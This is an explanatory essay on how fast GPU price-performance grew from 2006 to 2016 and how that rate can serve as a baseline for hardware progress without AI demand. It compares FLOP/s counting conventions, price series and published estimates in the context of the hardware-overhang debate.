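# GPU price-performance from 2006 to 2016 as a baseline for progress without AI demand

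## What the baseline is and the question it answers

The 2006 to 2016 baseline is an estimate of how fast computing would keep getting cheaper if AI companies stopped ordering chips. It is based on graphics chips from a decade when people bought them mainly for games, professional graphics and scientific computing. The chips' price-performance improved a great deal in those years without large AI orders, so its growth rate then is a reasonable first guess at how fast it would grow if those orders stopped.

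The question comes up mostly in arguments about pausing AI development. One common worry is "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving during the pause, so when it ends developers can immediately train much larger systems and AI capabilities jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* states the assumption behind this worry, that hardware progresses during the pause just as it would have anyway. The post casts doubt on that assumption because AI is one of the major markets for these chips. It contrasts this with the land speed record, which rose sharply in the 1960s once cars used jet engines developed for aircraft. Record-breaking cars were effectively none of the market for jet engines, so a halt in car racing could hardly have slowed the engines' development.

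AI was once in roughly that position with graphics chips, but it no longer is. Nvidia, the dominant maker, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts that share at about 93%. All other products, including gaming cards, brought in about $8 billion. AI Impacts is surely right that losing such a customer would mean less progress, and the baseline is a way to start estimating how much less.

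### Graphics chips, FLOP/s and number formats

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. GPUs were first built to draw images. Nvidia (2006) promoted the GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card released that November, for screens of up to 2560 by 1600 pixels, or about 4 million pixels. A game has to calculate a colour for each pixel many times a second. The calculations for one pixel mostly don't depend on those for the next, so a chip can do many of them at once. A computer's main processor, the CPU, is better at long chains of steps where each depends on the last. Nickolls and Kirk explain in *Graphics and Computing GPUs* that a GPU has more cores than a CPU, but simpler ones, and uses more of its transistors for arithmetic and fewer for keeping data nearby and other overhead. Neural networks suit this kind of chip because most of their work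 is multiplying large tables of numbers.

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation (some digits and an exponent), and an operation is one addition or one multiplication. The figure on a specification sheet is a theoretical peak, which anyone can work out from the design without running a program. The 8800 GTX has 128 cores that tick 1.35 billion times a second, and on each tick a core can do a multiplication and an addition together plus one more multiplication, which makes three operations:

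128 × 1.35 billion × 3 ≈ 518 billion FLOP/s

At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia (2007) gave the 8800 GTX's peak as 518 gigaflops, though real programs get less. The two cards in the 8800 family cost $599 and $449 at launch, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). The GTX was the better of the two, so its price was $599. Dividing 518 by 599 gives a price-performance of 0.87 gigaflops per dollar. The baseline is the yearly rate at which GPU price-performance grew from 2006 to 2016.

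Even this simple figure depends on how operations are counted. Another Nvidia brief plots the same card on a chart whose scale stops at 400 gigaflops, which is consistent with counting two operations per clock cycle. That count leaves out the extra multiplication and gives 346 gigaflops. If price-performance actually grew 30% a year for ten years, an analyst who mistakenly started the series from the lower figure would calculate growth of 35% a year.

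Differences in number format can also distort the comparison. FP64, FP32 and FP16 store each number in 64, 32 or 16 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but their circuits are smaller and faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance usually doubles when the length halves. FP64 on recent chips is an exception, running at a sixteenth of FP32's speed or less because AI has little use for it. Comparing an FP32 figure from one year with an FP16 figure from a later one can therefore show a doubling that has nothing to do with better manufacturing or lower prices. Nvidia's chips had FP32 arithmetic from 2006, FP64 from 2008 and FP16 only from 2016, so FP32 is the only one of the three that the hardware supported throughout the period.

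### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which price-performance rises in a year. A doubling time is the number of years it takes to double if that rate holds. For a growth rate *g*, written as a fraction, the conversion is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

At 30% growth a year, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, which is 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or 2.6 years. A doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, because the second year's gain builds on the first. People often divide 100% by the number of years instead, which wrongly gives 50%.

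Published estimates come in several units. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit an exponential curve, where a coefficient of β on time corresponds to a growth rate of *e*^β − 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Its figure for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 is 0.122, which is growth of about 32% a year (10^0.122 ≈ 1.32), or a doubling time of 2.46 years. That period runs five years past the end of the baseline, so this is not the figure to use for the baseline.

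Expressing every estimate as an annual growth rate also shows how much the differences between them compound. Over ten years, price-performance increases by a factor of about 9 at 25% a year and about 20 at 35%.

### Why the record starts in 2006

Graphics cards existed well before 2006, but the older ones were a different sort of machine, and their FLOP/s figures, where they exist, aren't comparable to those of later cards.

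Until then most GPUs had two kinds of processor. Vertex processors worked out where the corners of shapes fell on the screen, and pixel processors coloured the shapes in. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008) report in *NVIDIA Tesla* that pixel processors usually outnumbered vertex processors by about three to one, and that one kind often sat idle while the other was overloaded. Nvidia's 2006 brief gives the example of a chip with 4 vertex units and 8 pixel units, which runs a vertex-heavy scene at a speed of 4 and a pixel-heavy scene at 8. If all 12 units can do either job, both scenes run at 11. The GeForce 8800 made this change, with 128 identical cores that could take on any of the work. A peak figure for an older card adds up units that a single calculation could seldom use together.

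Numerical precision also varied between cards. The Radeon 9700 of 2002 calculated pixel colours with 24-bit arithmetic, while other cards used 32 bits. Nvidia's brief lists "weakly defined floating point precision" among the faults of the older designs.

The second change was in software. Before 2006, a scientist who wanted to use a GPU had to express the problem as a drawing task, because the chip could only be programmed through graphics commands. Nvidia's CUDA let people program it in a version of C, an ordinary programming language. Computer Graphics World's *Nvidia Introduces CUDA Architecture for Computing on GPUs* (2006) carried the announcement that November, and Nvidia's programming guide for version 1.0 (2007) is dated June 23, 2007. From about this point, people could use gaming cards for calculations unrelated to graphics, which is why the cards' price-performance in FLOP/s is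 worth tracking.

Epoch AI merged two existing datasets, dropped everything before 2006 and kept 470 GPUs. It gave two main reasons for the cutoff: cards from before general-purpose computing may not be comparable with later ones, and it could not check the older performance figures against the makers' data sheets. Its appendix lists fourteen older entries, from the GeForce 2 GTS Pro to the GeForce 6200, that have no published FLOP/s. The only older entry with a figure is the chip in Microsoft's Xbox 360 console of 2005, which Lindholm and colleagues single out as an early unified design. Among the 2006 cards, the GeForce 7900 GX2 has no figure but the 8800 GTX does. Epoch AI also admits that the old data "just looks fishy in the graph", which is weak evidence but probably prompted the checking.

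The series could start three years before the cut-off, since Nvidia's chart of gigaflops goes back to January 2003 and includes the GeForce FX 5800 and FX 5950 Ultra, both of which are on Epoch AI's list of cards without figures. But the longer series would mix two kinds of hardware, which would distort the growth rate at the point where the design changed.

However, starting in 2006 can make the growth rate sensitive to the exact starting point. The Associated Press reported that the 8800 chips had twice the power of the previous models. If the price stayed the same, a ten-year series that starts just before that doubling shows 39% annual growth, while one that starts just after it shows 30%. Fitting a line through hundreds of cards, instead of comparing the first card with the last, removes most of this difference.

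### What the baseline leaves out

"Without AI" means removing two things, and they behave differently.

One is AI-specific design, meaning changes to the chip itself that mainly help neural networks. Nvidia added hardware for FP16 arithmetic to its chips in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one step, in 2017. These changes let a chip do more arithmetic with the same number of transistors, but only for work that can use them. Because 2016 is the last year of the baseline period, an analyst has to check which performance figure is used for that year's cards.

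The other is AI-scale orders, the sheer amount of money AI companies spend. These orders fund research and factories, which should make computing cheaper over time, but they can also make it more expensive. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, and it is hard to imagine gamers alone supporting that. So it is not obvious whether AI orders raise or lower prices in the short run.

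The practical difference is that orders stop when the customers leave, but a design survives in the drawings, the software and the engineers who understand them. Epoch AI estimates that bit-operations per second per dollar (operations multiplied by the length of the numbers) have grown about 49% a year since 2023. That growth includes both effects, and subtracting a baseline from it would not show which of them caused it.

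The baseline includes other kinds of demand, because laboratories and engineering firms would still buy GPUs in a world without AI orders. The 2006 announcement of CUDA listed product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as intended uses. Nvidia's brief from the same month mentions artificial intelligence, but as something the CPU would have more time for inside a game once the GPU took over the physics.

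### Two worlds without AI demand

"Progress without AI demand" can refer to two counterfactuals that are easy to confuse. In the first, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) never took off, so nobody designed tensor cores for it or ordered chips to run it, and chips after 2016 kept improving for gamers and scientists. In the second, AI demand grew as it actually did but stops now, so the orders disappear while the designs and know-how remain.

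To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose price-performance is 1 in 2016. From then until 2026, it grows 30% a year in the baseline and 45% a year in the actual world. After 2026, it grows 30% a year in both.

| World | 2016 | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning never took off | 1 | 14 | 51 |
| AI demand stops in 2026 | 1 | 41 | 153 |

Both rows have the same growth rate after 2026, but their levels differ by a factor of three throughout. Someone who estimates how much computing a dollar would buy at the end of a pause by extending the old trend line from 2016 is using the wrong scenario, and their estimate will be off by that factor.

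The pause debate is about a halt in AI demand, but the evidence from 2006 to 2016 is closer to a world where deep learning never took off. If the old trend would have continued, the baseline can be used to estimate both the level and the growth rate of price-performance in that world. After a halt, the level would depend on the chips that exist when orders stop, so the baseline can only suggest the growth rate. Even that rate may not apply, because a chip industry that has just lost most of its revenue differs from one that grew by selling to gamers, and engineers can't repeat design gains they have already made.

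To estimate the baseline, we first choose a measure of performance and a price, then fit a growth rate to the cards of 2006 to 2016. Next, we work out how much of that growth came from better transistors and how much from better design, and find out who paid for it. We then measure what AI-specific design added after 2016 and check the baseline against the gaming cards sold since then before projecting it forward.

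## Choosing the measure of performance and the price

A growth rate depends only on how speed and price change over the decade. Halving the speed of every card in the series would make no difference to it. A choice matters when it affects the early cards differently from the late ones. If it changes the ratio between the last card and the first by a factor *k* over *n* years, then

new yearly growth factor = old growth factor × *k*^(1/*n*)

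where growth of 30% a year is a factor of 1.30. The 8800 GTX's two peak figures, with and without the extra multiplication, differ by 50%, but over ten years that moves the growth rate by only about five points. Most of the choices below matter less than that, but they can add up.

### Two operations per tick or three

Peak speed comes from a short formula:

peak FLOP/s = cores × clock speed × 2

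The 2 stands for the multiplication and addition that a core can do together on each tick. For the 8800 GTX, this gives

128 × 1.35 billion × 2 = 345.6 billion FLOP/s, or 345.6 gigaflops

TechPowerUp's *GeForce 8800 GTX*, an entry in a database of card specifications, lists this figure and notes that it rises to 518.4 when the extra multiplication is available.

The extra multiplication usually wasn't available. According to Beyond3D's *Measured Performance Discussion*, the site's testers got almost every other instruction to run at close to full speed but never saw the extra multiplication in general graphics work, because the circuit responsible was busy with other jobs, such as correcting for perspective. In *Where do all the little FLOPS come from?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Knax asked which figure was right. The answer was about 346 gigaflops, because the higher figure included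 graphics operations that CUDA programs couldn't use directly. Beyond3D's *Performance Estimates & Analysis* says that a CUDA programmer could, with difficulty, sometimes get half of the extra multiplications, for a peak of 432 gigaflops.

Nvidia used both counts. Its Hot Chips slides count three operations per tick, while another set of its slides, *A1 Architecture* (2006), counts two and calculates the peak of a faster card in the same family as 128 × 2 × 1.5 = 384 gigaflops. Some scientists used the higher count. *The Chamomile Scheme*, a paper on simulating many bodies that attract each other, calculates 518.4 gigaflops for the 8800 GTX. *Blasting through lattice calculations using CUDA* (2008) lists 518 for that card and 933 for its successor, the GTX 280.

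Counting three operations per tick is easier to defend for the GTX 280, because CUDA programs could use nearly all of its extra multiplications. But Cruz, Layton and Barba (2010), in *How to obtain efficient GPU kernels*, calculate both 622 and 933 gigaflops for its chip and note that researchers still disagreed about which was the peak. In the GTX 480 of 2010, the helper units no longer took part in this kind of arithmetic, and *GPGPU for orbital function evaluation with a new updating scheme* (2012) calculates 1,345 gigaflops by counting two operations per tick. Counting three therefore inflates the figures for Nvidia's cards from 2006 to 2009 but doesn't change those for later cards.

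Fitting a line through many cards doesn't reduce this error. In an invented series that improves 30% a year, with one Nvidia card a year from 2006 to 2016, counting three operations on the first four cards lowers the fitted growth rate to 23%. Getting only the first card wrong would have a smaller effect. If half the cards in each year came from AMD, whose figures don't have this problem, the fitted rate would be about 27%.

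The GTX 1080, Nvidia's top gaming card of May 2016, requires similar choices about clock speed and price. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080* lists 2,560 cores and a launch price of $599. The 8800 GTX also cost $599, so price cancels out of the comparison if that figure is used. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce GTX 1000 Series* gives two prices, $599 and $699 for the "Founders Edition", and two clock speeds, a base of 1,607 MHz and a boost of 1,733 MHz. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a chip can hold its boost clock only for a limited time before it gets too hot.

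| How the analyst treats the two cards | Growth per year, 2006 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Two operations per tick, boost clock, $599 | 40% |
| Same, but three operations per tick for the 8800 GTX | 35% |
| Same as the first row, but base clock for the GTX 1080 | 39% |
| Same as the first row, but $699 for the GTX 1080 | 38% |
| All three changes together | 31% |

These rates compare two hand-picked cards, so they don't estimate the baseline. But an analyst could defend each choice in the last row, and together those choices lower the growth rate by nine percentage points.

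Calculating peak performance from the specifications also catches mistakes. Dai (2019), in *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks*, lists the 8800 GTX as having 575 cores, which is roughly its main clock speed in megahertz. With that many cores, the formula would give about 1,550 gigaflops, but the survey's own figure is 345.6. Errors like this are common enough that Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, called looking up prices and speeds "a real mess".

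### FP32 or FP64

The formula above gives speed in FP32. In FP64, the same cards show almost no progress per dollar. In 2017 AI Impacts found that FP64 price-performance had become markedly worse over five years. Many of the processors it looked at either had no FP64 or ran it up to 32 times more slowly than FP32.

Nvidia's top gaming cards show how this happened. The specifications below come from Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 Founders Edition Video Card Review*, except the GTX 1080's $599 price and boost-clock speed.

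| Card | Release | FP32 gigaflops per dollar | FP64 speed relative to FP32 | FP64 gigaflops per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | 3.0 | 1/8 | 0.38 |
| GTX 680 | March 2012 | 6.0 | 1/24 | 0.25 |
| GTX 780 | May 2013 | 6.2 | 1/24 | 0.26 |
| GTX 980 | September 2014 | 9.1 | 1/32 | 0.28 |
| GTX 1080 | May 2016 | 14.8 | 1/32 | 0.46 |

From the first card to the last, FP32 per dollar grew 34% a year, while FP64 per dollar grew 4%. Manufacturing improved equally for both, but Nvidia gave FP64 a smaller share of each new chip. AI Impacts guesses that GPU makers in general were giving up FP64 performance to improve FP32.

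The GTX 480's hardware could do 672 gigaflops in FP64, but according to *GPGPU for orbital function evaluation with a new updating scheme*, Nvidia's driver limited it to 168. Nvidia probably did this to protect sales of its more expensive Tesla cards for scientific computing. An FP64 series for gaming cards would therefore partly reflect Nvidia's sales strategy. It is still the right series for measuring how much FP64 performance a physicist could buy in a gaming card.

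The baseline should use FP32 speeds to keep comparisons consistent across hardware, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does. FP16 arrived too late to use. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* dropped the FP16 speeds of 20 cards as apparent errors because they were about 60 times lower than the FP32 speeds. Those speeds may well have been real, because Nvidia's gaming cards of 2016 ran FP16 at 1/64 of their FP32 speed.

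### Peak speed, measured speed and memory bandwidth

No real program runs at exactly the peak, so AI Impacts also estimated the trend from measured speed. It used data from Passmark, a company that collects scores from people who run its benchmark, a standard test program, on their graphics cards. AI Impacts took old copies of Passmark's list of the 50 most cost-effective GPUs from an internet archive and followed the card at the 95th percentile, because the very best scores appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors. The trend fell within the range AI Impacts had estimated from peak speeds. This is some evidence that using peak speeds doesn't badly distort the trend, at least for the kind of work in Passmark's test, which AI Impacts admitted it didn't know much about.

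Measured speed also has errors. AI Impacts twice found that the same benchmark gave substantially different results after what seemed to be an update. Results also depend on the programmer. Cruz and colleagues' first version of one step of their calculation reached 20 billion operations per second on a GTX 280-class chip. After they redesigned their programs, they got over 500 billion from the same hardware. If the better program arrived with a newer card, the whole gain would look like hardware progress in a series of measured speeds.

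AI Impacts' impression was that real speed is a roughly constant fraction of peak speed. If so, using peak speed instead of real speed wouldn't affect the growth rate. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from the card's memory, gives a reason to doubt that the fraction is constant. Bandwidth rose from 86.4 gigabytes a second on the 8800 GTX to 320 on the GTX 1080. Both cards cost $599, so bandwidth per dollar grew only 15% a year, while peak FLOP/s per dollar grew 40%.

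An FP32 number takes up four bytes. In the time the 8800 GTX needed to fetch one number, it could do 16 operations, while the GTX 1080 could do 111. Suppose a program does 20 operations on each number it fetches. On the 8800 GTX arithmetic is the limit, and the program could in principle reach the full 346 gigaflops. On the GTX 1080 memory is the limit, and the program gets at most 1,600 gigaflops, or 18% of the peak. For its user, price-performance grew 17% a year. (Programs can partly avoid this by keeping data on the chip and reusing it.)

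The right measure depends on the work. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) describes two contrasting supercomputer benchmarks. HPL solves large, dense systems of equations and mostly tests arithmetic speed, while HPCG accesses memory irregularly and depends much more on memory bandwidth. Peak FLOP/s suits work like HPL, including the big matrix multiplications in neural networks, which use each number many times. Bandwidth is a better measure for work like HPCG. Measured speed is best for someone who has one program and can run it unchanged on every card.

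### Launch price or street price

A launch price is easy to find and applies to one date, but people keep buying cards after launch, often for less. AMD's Radeon HD 5850 launched at $259 and was selling for $184.90 in March 2011. At that price it gave more FLOP/s per dollar than anything else in the street-price data, but a launch-price series wouldn't show the discount.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) is the most careful attempt to use street prices. This time AI Impacts used Passmark for its prices and left the benchmark aside. It collected 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020, which seemed to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and combined them with peak speeds from TechPowerUp. The method had four steps:

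1. Adjust each price for inflation and divide it by the card's peak FLOP/s.
2. Split the data into ten-day periods and remove the cheapest 5% in each, to get rid of one-off bargains.
3. Take the cheapest remaining card in each period.
4. Fit an exponential curve through those cards.

AI Impacts included the second step because some cards briefly appeared at very low prices. When it checked a few of these, they seemed to be single cards or small batches, too few to build a large computer. It also treated each price as valid only at the time it was recorded, so old low prices didn't carry over to later dates.

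The data has gaps that this method can't fix. It doesn't include how many cards were available at a given price or what companies pay for cards in bulk, and it probably covers only American shops. AI Impacts checked it against a larger set of 319,147 prices from comparison sites, but that set has clear errors, including very cheap FirePro S7150 cards recorded as sold in 2014, two years before the card came out.

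From 2011 on, price-performance grew about 15% a year measured by street prices and 19% measured by launch prices. One possible reason is that the discount on older cards shrank. At the start of 2011, the best street price per FLOP/s was about a quarter below the best launch price. If that gap had closed by 2020, it would have lowered the yearly growth rate measured by street prices by three to four percentage points, roughly the whole difference.

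AI Impacts prefers street prices because they are closer to what people paid. That is the right choice for the years it covers, but its data starts in 2011, almost halfway through the baseline period. Using launch prices before 2011 and street prices afterward would create a false jump of about a third in price-performance, making growth of 30% a year over the ten years look like 34%.

Price-performance also depends on the kind of card. Nvidia's Tesla C870 had the same cores and peak speed as the 8800 GTX, but *Blasting through lattice calculations using CUDA* notes that the Tesla line cost more and offered extra memory and reliability. A series that has mostly gaming cards in one year and mostly Tesla cards in another will show a change in price-performance even if the chips are identical. Launch prices for professional cards are also less reliable. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a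 third of their data-centre GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find precise prices.

### Price wars and shortages

Competition can change GPU prices substantially within a few weeks. AMD's graphics division, ATI, released the chip in its Radeon HD 4870 on June 25, 2008, according to *Monte Carlo simulations on Graphics Processing Units* (2009). The card sold for $299 and competed with Nvidia's GTX 260, which cost $399. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 260 and GeForce 280 GTX Price Cuts Now Official* (2008) reported on July 14 that Nvidia had cut the GTX 260 to $299 and the GTX 280 from $649 to $499. Shops had already begun cutting prices, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 200 Prices Crashing* found some cards in the series 25% cheaper than a week earlier.

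When the price of the GTX 280 fell from $649 to $499, its performance rose from 0.96 to 1.25 gigaflops per dollar, counting two operations per core per clock cycle. That is a 30% gain with no change to the chip. If an eight-year comparison starting with this card showed growth of 30% a year using the $649 price, it would show 26% using the $499 price.

The new price was not a distortion, though. TechSpot's *Nvidia forced to cut GeForce GTX prices* says buyers had seen the cards as too expensive. The launch price is arguably the more unusual of the two, since it lasted only a few weeks. Even after the cuts, the GTX 280 was not especially good value. *On the utility of graphics cards to perform massively parallel simulation* (2009) put its retail price at just over double that of the older 8800 GT, for just over double the cores.

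Cryptocurrency pushed prices the other way. "Mining" a cryptocurrency means doing huge numbers of calculations to earn new coins, and for some currencies graphics cards did this well. In early 2018 popular Nvidia cards sold for about twice their official prices:

- The GTX 1060 with 6 GB of memory cost over $500 instead of $250, according to TechSpot's *Why Building a Gaming PC Right Now Is a Bad Idea*.
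- The GTX 1070 was close to $800 against a suggested $380 in Electronics360's *Cryptocurrency Boom is Driving GPU Prices Sky-high* (2018).
- The GTX 1080 was over $1,000 in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA "Pascal" and AMD "Vega" Graphics Card Prices Sizzle Stateside* (2018). Nvidia had by then lowered its official price to $499, as PC Gamer's *Hang onto your graphics cards, as cryptocurrency mining spikes GPUs prices* notes.

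A similar shortage in 2017 had already doubled the price of some cards, and Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect* says that the GTX 1070 was nearly impossible to find for more than a month. From the 8800 GTX to the GTX 1080 in January 2018, price-performance grew 36% a year at the official price and at most 28% at the shop price. Official prices can also be unrealistic in a shortage, because few people can buy at them.

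The 2017–18 shortage came after the baseline period, but an earlier one fell within it. In late 2013 and early 2014, people bought up AMD's Radeon cards to mine Litecoin, and shop prices rose well above the official ones. AI Impacts also fitted a trend to its street prices for 2011 to 2016 alone, to exclude the cryptocurrency rise of 2017, but that window includes the Litecoin shortage. Because the shortage falls almost exactly in the middle of the window, it hardly changes the slope of the fitted line, whereas a similar price rise in the first or last year would change it a lot.

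Miners aren't AI companies, so their demand belongs in a world without AI orders. But the series shouldn't start or end during a shortage, because shortages are temporary and the baseline is supposed to be a rate that can last.

### Inflation, electricity and the rest of the computer

Consumer prices in the United States rose a little under 2% a year from 2006 to 2016, so $599 was worth less at the end than at the start. To allow for this, multiply the growth factors:

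real growth factor = growth factor in ordinary dollars × inflation factor

With inflation of 1.8%, growth of 30% in ordinary dollars becomes 1.30 × 1.018, or about 32%, after adjusting for inflation. AI Impacts and Our World in Data make this adjustment with the consumer price index. Del Sozzo and colleagues use ordinary dollars, which leaves readers free to choose their own index. Either approach works, but comparing an adjusted rate with an unadjusted one introduces a difference of about two percentage points that is due to inflation rather than GPUs.

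A card also needs a computer around it and electricity to run. Suppose both the 8800 GTX and the GTX 1080 run non-stop for three years at their rated power of 155 and 180 watts, electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rest of the computer costs $600. (Rated power is only a rough guide to what a card really uses.)

| | 8800 GTX | GTX 1080 |
|---|---|---|
| Card | $599 | $599 |
| Electricity for three years | $489 | $568 |
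| Rest of the computer | $600 | $600 |
| Total | $1,688 | $1,767 |
| Gigaflops per dollar of total cost | 0.20 | 5.0 |

The full cost is almost three times the price of the card, but growth is still about 40% a year because the additional costs hardly changed. The card price is therefore enough for calculating a growth rate, but not for estimating what a large computer would cost or deciding whether old cards are still worth running. Even if an 8800 GTX were free, its electricity would cost about ten times as much per gigaflop as buying and powering a GTX 1080 for three years.

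### Recommended choices

For the 2006 to 2016 baseline, these choices seem best:

- Use peak FP32 speed. Makers publish it for nearly every card from late 2006 on, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the program. Anyone whose work is limited by memory should fit bandwidth per dollar as well and expect a much lower rate.
- Count two operations per tick on every Nvidia card, including those from 2006 to 2009. Programs could rarely use the third on the earliest cards, and it disappears from the count in 2010.
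- Use the boost clock where a card has one, since most published figures do. The base clock would lower the growth rate by about a point.
- Include only gaming cards, so that a change in the mix of products doesn't look like progress.
- Use launch prices for the main series, because they are the only prices that cover the whole decade. Take the price of the standard version, and repeat the fit with street prices from 2011 as a check.
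- Where a maker cuts a price within weeks of launch, as Nvidia did in 2008, run the fit with both prices. If the answer changes by more than a point or so, the series has too few cards.
- Adjust for inflation, because a dollar in 2016 bought less than a dollar in 2006, and give the unadjusted rate next to it for comparison with studies that don't.
- Leave out electricity and the rest of the computer when estimating growth, and add them back when estimating a budget.

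## Estimating the growth rate for 2006 to 2016

Published estimates of growth in GPU price-performance range from about 15% to 59% a year. Over ten years, the lowest rate multiplies the performance a dollar buys by 4 and the highest by 100. The estimates differ mostly because analysts used different cards, years and prices, though a couple of the figures also have other problems.

### Fitting a line to the cards

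A log-linear fit uses every card in the series, so the answer doesn't depend on just the first and the last:

1. Divide each card's peak FP32 speed by its launch price.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the result.
3. Plot the logarithms against the release dates, in years.
4. Find the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible.
5. Convert the slope of the line, β, into a growth rate, *e*^β − 1.

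Taking the logarithm of price-performance turns growth at a constant yearly percentage into a straight line, which is easy to fit. It also makes errors proportional, so a card with twice the price-performance of the trend counts the same in 2006 as in 2016. Without the logarithm, the fit would mostly follow the last few years, when the numbers are about 20 times larger.

The slope has a formula:

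β = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

Here *t* is a card's release date, *y* is the logarithm of its price-performance, and *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all the cards. The term (*t* − *t̄*) gives a card more influence on the slope the further its release date is from the average. This is why much of the argument about these estimates concerns a few cards from 2006 and 2007.

A constant growth rate is also an assumption. AI Impacts found that a linear trend fit its street prices from 2011 to 2020 fairly well too. It chose an exponential trend because earlier progress in computing had been exponential. That is reasonable, but those nine years of prices alone couldn't have shown which trend was right.

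### The published estimates as growth rates

Some estimates give the yearly fall in the price of computing instead of the rise in price-performance, and the two percentages aren't the same. If the price of a given amount of computing falls 13%, then what cost a dollar now costs 87 cents, and a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.87 = 1.149 times as much. A 13% fall in price is therefore a 15% rise in price-performance. In general, for a yearly fall of *d*,

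growth rate = 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) − 1

Other estimates give the number of years, *N*, for a tenfold improvement, which corresponds to a growth rate of 10^(1/*N*) − 1.

| Estimate | Period | Cards and prices | As published | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017, peak speed | Roughly 2007 to 2017 | Best-value cards, mostly launch prices | Tenfold in 10 to 16 years | 15% to 26% |
| AI Impacts, 2017, Passmark scores | To early 2017 | Near the top of a list of good-value cards, prices at the time | Doubling in 3.7 years | 21% |
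| AI Impacts, 2020, launch prices | November 2007 to January 2020 | Best-value cards, adjusted for inflation | Tenfold in 12.5 years | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2020, street prices | March 2011 to December 2016 | Best-value cards, adjusted for inflation | Tenfold in about 16 years | 15% |
| Median Group, 2018 | To 2018, with some cards from before 2006 | 223 Nvidia and AMD cards | Doubling in 1.5 years | 59% |
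| Epoch AI, all cards | 2006 to 2021 | 470 cards, one price each | Doubling in 2.46 years | 32% |
| Epoch AI, best-value cards | 2006 to 2021 | 57 cards, the best of each month | Doubling in 2.95 years | 26% |
| Baily and co-authors | 2007 to 2024 | Two Nvidia cards | Cost falling 24% a year | 27% |

AI Impacts' 2017 range is wide because it comes from reading a graph. The best cards had improved by between about 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) in eight years and ten times in ten years. Even the top of that range was well below the rate AI Impacts gives for computing in general over the previous quarter of a century, which is tenfold every four years, or 78% a year. Grace concluded at the time that progress "tentatively looks slower than usual".

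The outlier is the estimate from the Median Group, a small research group, of 59% growth a year, or a doubling every 1.5 years. Epoch AI reported problems in the group's estimates, and the group made corrections. Epoch AI doesn't explain what the problems were or whether the 59% figure is from before or after the corrections. Its own fit is a partial check, since it reused the Median Group's cards from 2006 on and found growth of 32% a year. The 59% figure should probably get no weight in the baseline.

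The figure from Baily and co-authors is easy to misread. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite it as an annual decline of about 24% in the cost of computing, based on a large database of GPUs. A 24% fall would mean growth of 32%. But the number can be reproduced from just two cards, the GeForce 8800 GT of 2007 (0.3 teraflops for $349) and the much later RTX 4060 (15.1 teraflops for $299). A teraflop is 1,000 gigaflops, so the cost per teraflop fell from $1,163 to $20. Taking the gap as 17 years, the calculation is

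ln(1,163 ÷ 20) ÷ 17 = 0.239

This is a slope in logarithms, like β above, and converts to a 21% yearly fall in cost, or 27% yearly growth in price-performance. Using the RTX 4060's actual release year, 2023, would raise the growth rate to nearly 30%. Either way, the estimate compares only two cards, and nearly half of the time between them falls after 2016.

### Average cards and best-value cards

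Epoch AI estimates from the same data that price-performance grew 32% a year for all cards and 26% a year for the best-value ones. These estimates can both be true if the best-value card's lead over the average card shrank, and on Epoch AI's trend lines that lead halved between 2006 and 2021.

Individual launches also suggest that some of the growth in the average came from expensive cards catching up with cheap ones, which can't continue forever. In June 2008, AMD's Radeon HD 4870 offered 4.2 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Nvidia's GTX 280, released the same month. In mid-2016, AMD's RX 480, arguably the HD 4870's successor, offered only 1.6 times as many as Nvidia's GTX 1080.

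The best-value rate is suited to estimating how much computing a careful buyer could get. The average rate is a better guide to how the whole product range improved, and it depends less on whether the dataset includes one unusually good deal. AI Impacts' estimates all follow cards at or near the best value, which is much of the reason they are lower than Epoch AI's main figure.

Changes in which cards are sampled can also make price-performance appear to grow faster than chip improvements alone would explain. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to 26 GPUs used in machine-learning research and found a doubling time of 2.07 years, or 40% growth a year. The older cards in that group offered middling value for money, while the newer ones were among the best. Epoch AI suspects that laboratories became more willing to buy top GPUs. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the growth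 rate is wide, from 25% to 57%, and the difference from the other cards may be noise.

### Launch prices and street prices

AI Impacts' street-price estimate is the only one that stops at the end of 2016, but it starts in 2011. It is also the lowest in the table. Extending the window to early 2020 barely changes it, so the GPU shortage caused by cryptocurrency mining in 2017 and 2018 isn't the reason it is low.

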